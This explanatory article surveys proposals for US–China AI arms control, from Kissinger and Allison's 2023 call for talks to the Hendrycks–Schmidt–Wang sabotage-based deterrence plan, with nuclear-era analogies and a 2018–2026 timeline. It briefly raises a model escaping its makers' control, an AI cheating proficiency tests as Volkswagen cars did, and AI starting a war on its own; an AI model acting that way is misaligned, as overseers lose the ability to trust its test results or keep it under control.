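# Kissinger, Schmidt, Musk and the Case for US–China Arms Control on AI

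## Who called for US–China arms control on AI, and what did they mean by it?

Between 2021 and 2026, a few prominent Americans outside government argued that the United States and China would have to deal with each other over the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagreed about how. In October 2023, Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, called on Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet privately and discuss limits on AI. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, they took as their guide the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow were enemies but still found it in their interest to discuss nuclear weapons and restrain them.

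Seventeen months later, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had written two books with Kissinger, co-wrote a harsher plan. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that the great powers hold each other back by threatening to sabotage the most dangerous AI projects. They worried about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and about what a state might do to its rivals if it built such an AI first.

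### The advocates

Kissinger became national security adviser in 1969 and served as secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, and in those years he negotiated the first limits on American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that, at 99, Kissinger was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. Kissinger died in November 2023, less than seven weeks after his essay with Allison came out.

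Allison became known for his study of the Cuban missile crisis and worked at the Pentagon in the 1990s. He continued to make the nuclear comparison after Kissinger's death. In a paper for the Aspen Institute, Allison (2024) recommended the joint essay as a starting point for anyone who wanted to learn from nuclear history.

Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body created by Congress that delivered its final report in 2021. He and Kissinger wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT, and *Genesis* (2024) with Craig Mundie.

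Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft, became its chief research and strategy officer and still advises the company, according to Planet Word's *Craig Mundie*. In February 2025, he said in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* that he wanted industry and government leaders to settle on a treaty-like agreement for the use of AI. Schmidt published the sabotage plan a month later, so Kissinger's two surviving co-authors on *Genesis* were recommending quite different things. Mundie also helped shape Thomas Friedman's New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, which told hawks in both capitals that they were deluded if they thought the two AI superpowers could safely remain hostile to each other.

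Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2023 he founded an AI developer, xAI. That year he also backed a call for a six-month pause in AI development and said, after a trip to China, that leaders there took the risk seriously. Schmidt also runs a business, having become chief executive of the rocket company Relativity Space in March 2025, the month of the sabotage plan (Kovac, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO’s Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*). Of the five, only Musk founded a company that competes to build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, so he had a direct stake in any limit on them.

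None of the five held public office when he made his case, and none could commit the United States to anything.

### Terms from the nuclear age

**Deterrence** means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its benefits. It requires both the means to carry out the threat and an opponent who believes you are willing to use them. Kissinger and Allison cite a US intelligence estimate from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that even after a successful American first strike, the Soviet response might kill 62 million Americans. That harm would have far outweighed any benefit of striking first.

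**Mutual assured destruction (MAD)** is the nuclear condition in which neither side can attack without bringing on its own destruction. Washington and Moscow did not simply choose it as a policy. Both tried to escape it and could not, in part because missile submarines would survive a first strike that destroyed every bomber and land-based missile. Hendrycks and Schmidt, in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, credit this standoff with preventing catastrophic conflict for decades. Kissinger and Allison give it much of the same credit, but they put more weight on what the two governments went on to negotiate while under that threat.

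That was **arms control**: tacit or explicit limits that rivals accept on weapons or their use, to make war less likely or less destructive. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither would feel pressed to strike first in a crisis. Such agreements can end. The United States left that treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* covers the 2019 withdrawal and the 2023 suspension.

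When Kissinger and Allison asked for a conversation about "AI arms control", they did not specify which kind of arms control they meant. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, apply the term to agreements about any stage of a weapon's life, from research to use in war, and include unwritten restraint. Their longer study, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), distinguishes between measures that deny access to a technology, bans on making a weapon, caps on how many weapons a state may hold, and rules on how armies may use them. For AI, these might be export controls on chips, a ban on some type of system, a cap on the size of training runs, or a rule that a person must approve every strike.

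**Verification** is checking that the other side keeps an agreement. To verify the 1972 missile limits, each superpower relied on its own intelligence services. Inspectors can see more than satellites can, but states resist them because the openness that proves compliance may also show a rival where to attack, a point Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

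**Nonproliferation** means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or to non-state groups. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, 186 countries have promised not to build nuclear arsenals. American and Soviet interests came closest to matching on nonproliferation, because any new state or group with a bomb could threaten both countries.

**Track II talks** are unofficial talks between private experts from rival countries, who have no power to bind their governments. Track 1 talks are formal talks between diplomats and other officials (DefenseScoop, 2024). The best-known nuclear example of Track II is the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have kept up such talks on AI through some bad years in US–China relations. According to Brookings'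 *From Geneva* (2026), mutual interest, not mutual trust, sustained them.

### Four ways to deal with one dangerous project

People who want the US and China to "do something together" about AI may mean a safety dialogue, an agreed limit, a pause in development or deterrence. These require very different actions from a government, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose an American company prepares to train a model that could do AI research without people, each version designing the next. A Chinese company has a similar plan and is a year behind. The Chinese government learns of the American project and fears that the model might escape its makers' control, or that it might stay under control and give the United States a lead that China could never close.

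In a safety dialogue, the training goes ahead. American officials tell their Chinese counterparts how they test such a model, which results would alarm them and whom to call if something goes wrong, and Chinese officials do the same for their own company. Neither side has promised to stop, so there is no promise to verify. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends beginning with how to test models for extreme risks, because the tests in both countries are new and mostly unstandardized. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Xu and Sun, 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*). In September 2026 they agreed on a Super Intelligence Dialogue (SI Dialogue) and a direct line for warning of serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"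 dialogue amid AI tensions*), whereas Schmidt and his co-authors reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability. When the two sides announced the line, it was not clear which incidents would justify using it. Such a dialogue addresses Beijing's first fear but does almost nothing about the second.

The two governments might agree, for example, that nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute (computing power) until outside inspectors have tested its predecessor. Washington would have to impose that rule on private firms and let Beijing confirm that they obeyed, and Beijing would have to do the same in return. According to Lamberth and Scharre, a limit is feasible when the line is clear, the parties are able to keep to it, each can verify the other's conduct, and few countries need to take part. Only two countries are at the frontier, so the last condition looks manageable,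 but the other three do not. An unclear limit could be enough to defeat a draft treaty. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for Trump and Xi to sign a treaty under which no one may develop unsafe AI. The two sides would then have to agree on what "unsafe" means and how to measure it.

Limits on use are easier to state, but they would not restrict the invented project. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes this as their first substantive statement on AI and national security. Two years later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi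 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment would limit which AI systems the two countries' companies could train.

A pause stops the training run and every comparable one in both countries, however careful the developers are. Washington would give up part of its lead, and each government would need assurance that the other country's machines were really idle. Musk and the other signatories of a March 2023 open letter asked laboratories to hold off for at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories did not act quickly. Kissinger and Allison thought this hopeless. They wrote that no great power in history had ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Hendrycks and colleagues are just as critical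 of a voluntary pause, since armed forces want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that would be the reason for pausing, and neither side could be sure that the other had stopped.

Deterrence does not require a signed agreement. Beijing would monitor the American project through its intelligence services and warn that it would disable the training if the company went too far, first by hacking and in the extreme case by attacking the data center. Washington would make the same threat against the Chinese company. If both governments believed the threats, both would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they consider it a strength that it does not depend on long treaty negotiations. But each government would have to know what is happening inside the other's data centers, have the means to stop it, and judge that sabotage would not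 start a war.

By this classification, Kissinger and Allison wanted dialogue first and limits later, with the distant goal of an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Mundie wanted an agreed limit. In 2023 Musk wanted a pause, and in 2025 Schmidt wanted deterrence. Only Kissinger and Allison's position and Mundie's are arms control in the ordinary sense.

Schmidt's case is less clear-cut than it looks, though, because arms control can be tacit. If fear of sabotage led both countries to leave certain models unbuilt, the result would resemble an unwritten limit. Fear of the other side's response also sustains many written limits. Lamberth and Scharre find that states comply mostly because they expect rivals to answer a violation in kind. That means building the forbidden weapon too, whereas under MAIM a state would attack its rival's property, possibly in peacetime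 and on the rival's own soil, even if the two governments had never agreed on what was forbidden.

### Timeline, 2018–2026

The dates of the 2026 Beijing summit come from the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The dates of that year's Washington and Shenzhen summits come from Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

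| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | Kissinger publishes "How the Enlightenment Ends" in *The Atlantic* |
| November 2021 | Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher publish *The Age of AI* |
| 16 November 2022 | Kissinger speaks about AI and arms control at Washington National Cathedral |
| June 2023 | Musk reports on talks about AI risk with Chinese leaders |
| 13 October 2023 | Kissinger and Allison publish *The Path to AI Arms Control* |
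| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| 5 March 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues publish *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington; the two governments agree on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel |
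| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

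## How did Kissinger come to treat AI as a problem of arms control?

Kissinger became interested in AI by accident, and at first he did not treat it as a weapons issue. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he recalled that around 2015 he nearly skipped a conference session on AI, but stayed after hearing the opening minutes. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge the world's champions. In a later telling, Schmidt stood at the door and talked him into going back in.

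The essay is about reason and what might replace it. Kissinger argued that the Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas, which a new technology, the printing press, then spread. With AI, a powerful technology had come first, without a philosophy to guide it. He worried that AI would do things its makers never intended, as when the chatbot Tay, designed to talk like a friendly 19-year-old, produced racist messages. He also thought AI might change how people think and what they value, and that it might reach correct answers without being able to explain them, leaving societies with decisions that nobody understood.

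Kissinger's essay mentions neither China nor nuclear weapons. He complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition. He asked the US government for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

Over the next three years, Kissinger's worry about AI shifted from the philosophical to the strategic. In 2019 he spoke at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, and Gizmodo reported that he scolded developers for not thinking through what they were building. At 97 he told a German newspaper that the United States and China had to guard against an all-out AI conflict, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict*. In the same interview he said that the United States needed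 to keep up a high level of performance in AI. By then he was meeting regularly with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and the timing suggests that they helped bring about the shift.

If the people who run an AI system cannot explain why it acted, their rivals are even less likely to predict what it will do.

### The security argument of *The Age of AI*

The three men published *The Age of AI* in November 2021. Kissinger and Schmidt went through its security argument soon afterward in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. Kissinger gave a starker version in an interview for a Financial Times column, *US and China must heed Kissinger’s stark warnings*.

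Kissinger said in the lecture that nuclear weapons were a "much more transparent technology" than AI. They were large and each side could count the other's, but a spy plane can't photograph an AI program. The Financial Times column reports his view that neither country knew enough about AI to tell whether China was ahead, or what China could do with a lead.

Attribution is the next difficulty. Radar can usually trace a missile to its origin, but a software attack may leave no clear sign of where it came from. If a country's power grid fails in the middle of a crisis, its leaders may not know whether to blame their main rival, a third state or a fault in the grid.

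Both problems weaken deterrence, which depends on knowing roughly what an opponent can do and whom to punish. Kissinger pointed out that nuclear strategists could at least imagine some symmetry between the damage each side would suffer. A government that can't do this might underrate its rival and provoke it, or overrate it and strike early out of fear. He compared this to the years before 1914, when Britain and Germany understood so little of each other's aims that an assassination in Sarajevo could set off a world war. According to Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, the book's most important theme is this danger that a minor event could tip two uncertain and suspicious blocs into war.

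Speed increases the danger. Schmidt said that people may not have time to decide anything in a fast cyberwar, and that a computer might start a war because it had misread the evidence. Even a computer that read the evidence correctly might make a choice no commander would. Schmidt's example was a machine that correctly works out that winning requires letting the enemy sink an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people aboard. Kissinger added that a system might share its owners' goals but differ slightly from them at the start on the best means, and that this gap could be very wide after five years.

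The claim that AI cannot be counted is stronger for software than for the data centers that train the largest models. These are big buildings full of specialized chips, and Schmidt's later sabotage plan relied on rivals being able to watch them.

Kissinger wanted governments above all to talk to each other. He said in the lecture that Washington and Beijing had not even begun to work out whether restraints were possible and what they might be. He also wanted each country to do its own thinking. He remembered seminars at Harvard, MIT and Caltech where scholars worked out the ideas that arms control later drew on, and he saw nothing like them for AI. He wanted a national group of leading figures to take up the problem, and companies to study the consequences of their discoveries.

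Schmidt said that the book's main concern in defense was launch-on-warning systems, weapons that fire as soon as a computer reports an attack. He and Kissinger wanted people to keep control of these weapons and diplomats to discuss the issue before a disaster, whereas the nuclear doctrines had come only after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the first Soviet bomb.

Kissinger said arms control had been a way for the two sides to educate each other, and that by thinking through how someone might cheat, they had discovered ways to prevent catastrophe. On this view, talks are worth holding even when no treaty is in sight, which matters a great deal for AI because nobody yet knows how to limit it.

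Kissinger also acknowledged that such talks would be difficult, because warning a rival about a dangerous use of AI may mean describing one it has not thought of yet. He answered "I don't know" when the moderator, Judy Woodruff, asked whether China's leaders were open to them.

The book advised the United States to compete and negotiate at the same time, much as Washington had done with missiles. Gizmodo's *The US and China Are Gearing Up for an AI Cold War* quotes its warning that if America and its allies halted work on military AI, the result would be "a less balanced world", with less regard for democratic accountability. In *Book Review*, written for the US Army War College, defense researcher Russell Glenn (2023) counted the need for international agreements on the use of AI among the book's primary themes, but thought readers who knew the field would learn little about AI itself.

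Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, was much harsher. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he complained that the alarm of the 2018 essay had disappeared and that Kissinger and his co-authors treated AI's advance as inevitable. He quoted their warning that opponents of AI would "merely cede the future" to braver people. Rotenberg is right about the fatalism, at least in the lines he quotes, but much of the alarm survived in the passages on war, which he mentions only briefly.

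Another of Rotenberg's objections weakens the case for arms control more. The authors proposed licensing AI systems after testing their proficiency, and he replied that a clever system could cheat the test, just as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. He was writing about domestic regulation, but an inspector checking a treaty limit on what AI may do would face the same problem, and a foreign government might help hide the cheating.

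Rotenberg, who was also in the audience for the lecture, asked how the United States could advance democratic values through its AI policy. Kissinger replied that a government's first objective toward other governments had to be security, so that no country gained a dominant position. He said that spreading democratic values was important, but that he did not yet know how to approach it. He had followed the same order of priorities in his dealings with Moscow and Beijing in the 1970s.

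### Words for Biden to say to Xi

Kissinger made a more definite proposal a year later, speaking by video to a forum at Washington National Cathedral on 16 November 2022. He said that unless the leading powers found ways to limit AI's reach, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". He suggested that Biden could open the conversation with Xi by saying that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions on AI-driven warfare, that neither could gain a one-sided advantage from it, and that they should therefore agree, as a first principle, not to fight a high-tech war against each other.

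Each government would then set up a small institution to keep its leader informed of the dangers, and the two institutions might stay in contact about how to reduce them. Ignatius also reports that the difference from nuclear weapons that troubled Kissinger most was that an AI system might perceive a threat and start a war on its own.

The proposal had the advantage that neither side would have to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. But it depended on the middle step, that no advantage is possible, which Kissinger asserted without showing why it was true. A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive has little reason to accept that claim. Only a year before, Kissinger had said that nobody could tell who was ahead or what a lead was worth. Ignatius adds that, according to US officials, China would not discuss limits on its nuclear weapons until it had caught up with the United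 States and Russia. If Beijing applied the same rule to AI, it would put off talks until it had caught up there too.

In interviews in 2023, when ChatGPT was in wide use, Kissinger said he wanted to draw attention to AI as he once had to nuclear weapons, but he called AI a "totally new problem" (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*). That May he also told The Economist that machines might come to impose pandemics, and spoke of "any field of human destruction" (Fortune, 2023). The 2021 argument had been mostly about war and the systems that might start one. Now he was also worried about biological threats, which need not come from a state, so an agreement between two presidents would do less to prevent them.

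In an essay quoted in New Oxford Review's *Peace, They Rarely Say*, Kissinger urged a negotiated peace in Ukraine and ranked strategies for controlling advanced technology alongside climate change in importance. His October essay with Allison, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, repeated that AI is hard to observe.

### What he raised in Beijing

Kissinger, who had just turned 100, went to China between the May interviews and the October essay. The State Department said he went "under his own volition" and did not represent the US government, according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's President Xi*.

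Kissinger and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, discussed AI and the war in Ukraine when they met on 19 July 2023, according to the state-run newspapers Global Times and China Daily (2023). Both accounts mention AI only briefly at the end, after the usual material on Taiwan and US–China relations, and neither reports what either man said about it.

Xi received Kissinger the next day, with Wang Yi present. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), does not mention AI. It covers Kissinger's more than 100 visits to China, Xi's three principles for relations between the two countries, and Kissinger's view that Americans should understand how much the one-China principle matters to Beijing. Such readouts are selective, so Xi and Kissinger may have discussed AI, but if they did, the Chinese government chose not to publicize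 it.

In March 2025 Schmidt talked about his friend Kissinger at the Nixon Library in California. According to the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025), Kissinger at 100 was making diplomatic efforts to start AI arms limitation talks between the United States and China. The Foundation's summary names no Chinese official and no meeting.

Allison spoke to Kissinger soon after the trip and described the conversation to Wilson two years later, in *An Interview with Graham Allison on a Trump-Xi Deal*. He mainly remembered Kissinger's judgment that Xi was thinking more seriously than any other leader Kissinger had met about a "strategic concept" to stabilize relations. Allison did not mention AI, which is only weak evidence that Xi had shown no strong interest in AI limits. Allison might be expected to remember such interest, since he and Kissinger published their essay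 on the subject that autumn, but Wilson had not asked him about AI.

The records show that Kissinger discussed AI with Wang Yi, and Schmidt's account supports the view that Kissinger was trying to start talks. Neither establishes whether he raised the idea with Xi or, if he did, how Xi replied.

### *Genesis*

Kissinger wrote his last book with Schmidt and Mundie, who replaced Huttenlocher as co-author. It came out a year after Kissinger's death. Schmidt said at the Nixon Library that the three men wanted to explore how to handle a technology that exceeds human intelligence, how to balance power in a world that has it, and how to preserve human values.

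The starting point had changed since 2021. In the lecture on *The Age of AI*, Schmidt said the book treated a race for general intelligence, meaning machines with something like human creativity, as a possibility with no predictable date. He himself guessed that machines would begin to choose their own problems in about fifteen years. *Genesis* is about machines smarter than people.

That makes human control a harder question. In 2021, human control of a weapon could mean that a person must decide before it fires. When the machine is cleverer than its operator, the operator can still give that approval but may no longer be able to judge whether the machine is right. Kissinger had anticipated this problem in the lecture, where he said his deepest concern was to keep the human mind self-reliant enough to be "at least an equal partner" to AI, and admitted that he did not know how.

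Kissinger and Schmidt leaned toward different views on who would hold the most powerful AI systems. In the 2021 lecture, Kissinger said that no country would accept another's monopoly over a major technology. He wanted a commercial relationship in which each side had significant capacity but neither had a dominant one. Schmidt said at the same event that if machines came to think as well as people, the United States would want to get there first, so that no other country could use them against it. When he presented *Genesis* at Harvard with Allison in November 2024, Schmidt listed centralization among the dangers of AI, according to Russia Matters' *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024).

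Together, those two statements describe an alarming situation in which each country tries to be first and neither will tolerate the other's success. The 2021 remark was about a distant possibility, but Schmidt's 2025 sabotage plan started from almost exactly this predicament. Mundie, by contrast, was taking part in unofficial exchanges with Tsinghua University and Chinese AI companies by May 2026, as Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* noted.

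### Business, Beijing and the value of an old friend

Kissinger also had a business reason to want good relations with China. He was chairman of the consulting firm Kissinger Associates when he gave the 2021 lecture, and access to Xi is valuable to a consultant. The New York Times' *Kissinger Met with Xi and Other Powerful Figures into His 100th Year* (2023) called him a "former diplomat and business consultant" with a gift for placing himself next to power. A critic could reasonably ask whether he would have told Americans to confront Beijing, even if he thought they should.

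Some readers believed Kissinger's business had influenced his writing. *Artificial intelligence*, a review of *The Age of AI*, found the book's chapter on big technology platforms mealy-mouthed, "as if wary of offending any particular business or government". The reviewer also objected that the book does not discuss the camps in which China has imprisoned many Uyghurs with the help of AI. Those gaps are real, but they are weak evidence about Kissinger's business because he had two co-authors, one of whom used to run Google. His habit of putting security between states ahead of values would also explain why the book does not discuss the camps.

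No client of the firm has been tied to anything Kissinger recommended on AI, and some of his advice was unlikely to please Beijing. He wanted the United States to stay strong in AI, and in a book he co-wrote, he opposed halting American military work on it. His enthusiasm for talks with a rival also dated from the missile negotiations with the Soviet Union.

There is better evidence that Beijing found him useful. The Japan Times (2023) described his welcome as a tried tactic of "enlisting old friends" to get China's message across. Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo of Fudan University similarly told Global Times that Wang Yi had used his meeting with Kissinger to send the Biden administration a message that it should have the courage to change its China policy. Some critics also doubted how well Kissinger understood his hosts. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* calls the opening chapter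 of his 2011 book *On China* a checklist of orientalist fallacies.

Kissinger's standing also gave him access to Chinese officials that American officials lacked. China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, had refused to meet the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, in Singapore earlier in 2023 because Washington would not lift its sanctions on him. Li did meet Kissinger in Beijing, as Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China’s top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks* reported, though he used the occasion to blame "some people in the United States" for the breakdown in communication. The BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023) suggested that Kissinger could serve as a backchannel between the governments. They had no official talks on AI at the time.

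Kissinger's conflict of interest matters more for some of his claims than for others. Engineers and intelligence officers can test his argument that AI is hard to count and attacks are hard to trace, regardless of who paid him. But his report that Xi was looking for a strategic concept rests on a private conversation with a host who had reason to flatter him, and it reached the public through a friend who shared his hopes.

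## What did Kissinger and Allison propose in October 2023?

Kissinger's essay with Allison grew out of a small private seminar on AI that the two men had co-chaired for about two years. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, Allison recalled telling Kissinger at first that the subject was beyond people without technical training. Kissinger insisted, and Schmidt tutored them both. The other members included Mundie, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and James Manyika of Google. Kissinger kept pressing the group on whether and how anyone could constrain the most catastrophic uses of AI.

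The argument of *The Path to AI Arms Control* can be laid out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were mortal enemies, racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and they still found interests in common and acted on them.
2. If nobody constrains AI, it could bring catastrophe to the United States and the rest of the world.
3. Only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, so an understanding between two governments could go a long way.
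4. AI is advancing and spreading fast, so that opportunity is a narrow one.

Therefore the two presidents should talk now, even though nobody can say how the technology will turn out.

The first premise improves on the wording Kissinger had suggested to Biden a year earlier, which would work only if Xi agreed that no advantage was possible. In the essay, he and Allison point out that Washington and Moscow made their first agreements while each was still trying as hard as it could to get ahead. Neither wanted other countries to get the bomb. Each also had reason to fear that a rogue group inside the other's borders might steal one, so they told each other how they guarded their weapons. With AI, Washington and Beijing might have a similar shared interest, whoever is ahead, because a terrorist who used it to design a virus could threaten both.

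But the nuclear record shows only that rivals can find such interests. The essay offers very little evidence that China's leaders see them in AI. Kissinger and Allison say their discussions with "key scientists in both governments" made them confident that talks would be productive. They don't name the scientists or report what they said, and scientists would not decide whether China accepted a limit.

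### What the nuclear history is meant to teach

Kissinger and Allison begin with a failed attempt to control nuclear weapons. At the end of the Second World War, Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, proposed that the United States share its monopoly of the atomic bomb with Stalin and Churchill, so that the great powers could jointly prevent its spread. President Harry Truman had a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, work out how. Acheson proposed a new United Nations authority that would be the only owner of atomic weapons. The United States would hand over its bombs and share its secrets with the other members of the Security Council, and no country would be allowed to build a bomb or make the material for one.

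In 1946 Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations to negotiate what became known as the Baruch Plan. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb. For Kissinger and Allison, the plan is a warning against any scheme that requires a great power to entrust its security to someone else. It also shows that hard-headed people can be drawn to such schemes when a weapon is new, since Stimson, who had just helped to win a world war, was drawn to one.

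More modest steps worked better. American engineers invented permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted a series of limits, some of them unwritten. Kissinger and Allison explain the purpose of several of these limits but mostly leave the reader to draw the lesson for AI.

| Agreement | What the two sides accepted | What it is meant to teach |
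|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding on surveillance | Neither would interfere with the other's surveillance of its territory | Rivals can show restraint without a treaty when it lowers the risk of a mistake |
| Test ban (1963) | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere | A limit can protect each side's own citizens, in this case from fallout |
| Nonproliferation Treaty (1968) | A joint effort to stop the bomb from spreading | Rivals can work together against a danger from third parties |
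| Strategic arms limitation treaties (1972, 1979) | Limits on the growth of missile launchers | Two sides can slow a race before they are ready to reverse it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limits on missile defenses | Holding back a defense can make both sides safer in a crisis |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | No intermediate-range missiles | Rivals can give up a whole class of weapon |
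| START (1991) and New START (2010) | Fewer launchers | Limits on growth can lead to cuts |

The early entries are more useful precedents for AI. The two governments limited their missiles only after each had enough to destroy the other in any war, and no comparable standoff in AI existed in 2023. They had already agreed to the test ban and reached the understanding on surveillance, for reasons that did not depend on a balance of forces.

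### Three differences they concede

Kissinger and Allison write that "history is not a cookbook" and that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter at least as much as the similarities.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is being built by companies rather than governments. In 2023, scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms were far ahead of anyone in government. The companies were also competing fiercely, and Kissinger and Allison were certain they would undervalue national interests when weighing risks against rewards. A promise from Biden to Xi would therefore mean little unless Biden could make American companies keep it, which is why half of the essay's recommendations are domestic.

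The second difference is that AI is digital and so, as Kissinger had been saying since 2021, hard to count. He and Allison add that the superpowers accepted limits where they could check on each other, which makes the difficulty of counting AI a serious obstacle to limiting it. But this is hard to reconcile with their third premise, that only two countries can train the most advanced models, partly because only two have enough computing capacity. If that capacity is scarce enough to keep every other country from training such models, inspectors might be able to count it, a possibility Kissinger and Allison do not pursue.

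The third difference between AI and nuclear weapons is speed. Nuclear arms control developed over decades, but Kissinger and Allison believe AI is moving too fast for long negotiations. They want restraints in place before each society builds AI into its security system and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years, or by about 2028. Yet the last step they recommend is a formal negotiation to create an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Nonproliferation Treaty took another eleven. Kissinger and Allison don't explain how AI diplomacy could go so much faster.

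### Why not a pause, a halt or a global regulator?

Kissinger and Allison dismiss three better-known proposals in one paragraph. Musk had called for a six-month pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like today's methods, wanted to abolish the technology. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI companies, wanted a global governmental body to control it. Kissinger and Allison argue that all three proposals repeat ideas that failed with nuclear weapons, because each would require leading states to subordinate their own sovereignty. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own nuclear weapons.

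This argument works best against Yudkowsky. If no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival, the United States and China are unlikely to start with AI. The argument is much less convincing against Musk, because a six-month pause doesn't require a government to give up anything permanently, and the superpowers did agree to limit missile defenses. Kissinger and Allison could have made the stronger objection that Schmidt and his co-authors later raised, that neither government could check on the other.

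Marcus's idea is closer to Kissinger and Allison's than they acknowledge, because they also want an international agency eventually. The difference seems to be how much power the agency would have. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites that remain under national control, whereas Acheson's authority would have owned the weapons. Kissinger and Allison evidently thought states would accept the first kind of body and refuse the second, but they never draw this distinction.

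### The recommendations

At home, *The Path to AI Arms Control* asks for the following:

- Every company able to train new AI models, and every company or research group developing them, should set up a group to study the human and geopolitical consequences of its work.
- The president and Congress should create a national commission of respected, nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The model is Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
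- That commission should propose mandatory safeguards. One would be a continuing assessment of the computing power needed to train models such as GPT-4. Another would oblige companies to test each new model for extreme risks before releasing it.

Abroad, it asks for these:

- Biden and Xi should meet privately, perhaps right after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco that November. Each should say how he personally judges the risks, what his country is doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it keeps its companies from exporting dangers to others.
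- The two presidents should create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists, along with others who have thought about the consequences, to prepare their next round of talks.
- Scientists from the various countries that build large models should hold their own dialogue with members of the national commissions.
- Governments should then open formal negotiations, at first only among countries with advanced AI programs, on an international framework and an agency comparable to the IAEA.

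Kissinger and Allison model the advisory group on Track II talks, but the US and Chinese presidents would set it up. That might give the scientists a hearing that ordinary Track II groups lack, while leaving them less free to speak for themselves.

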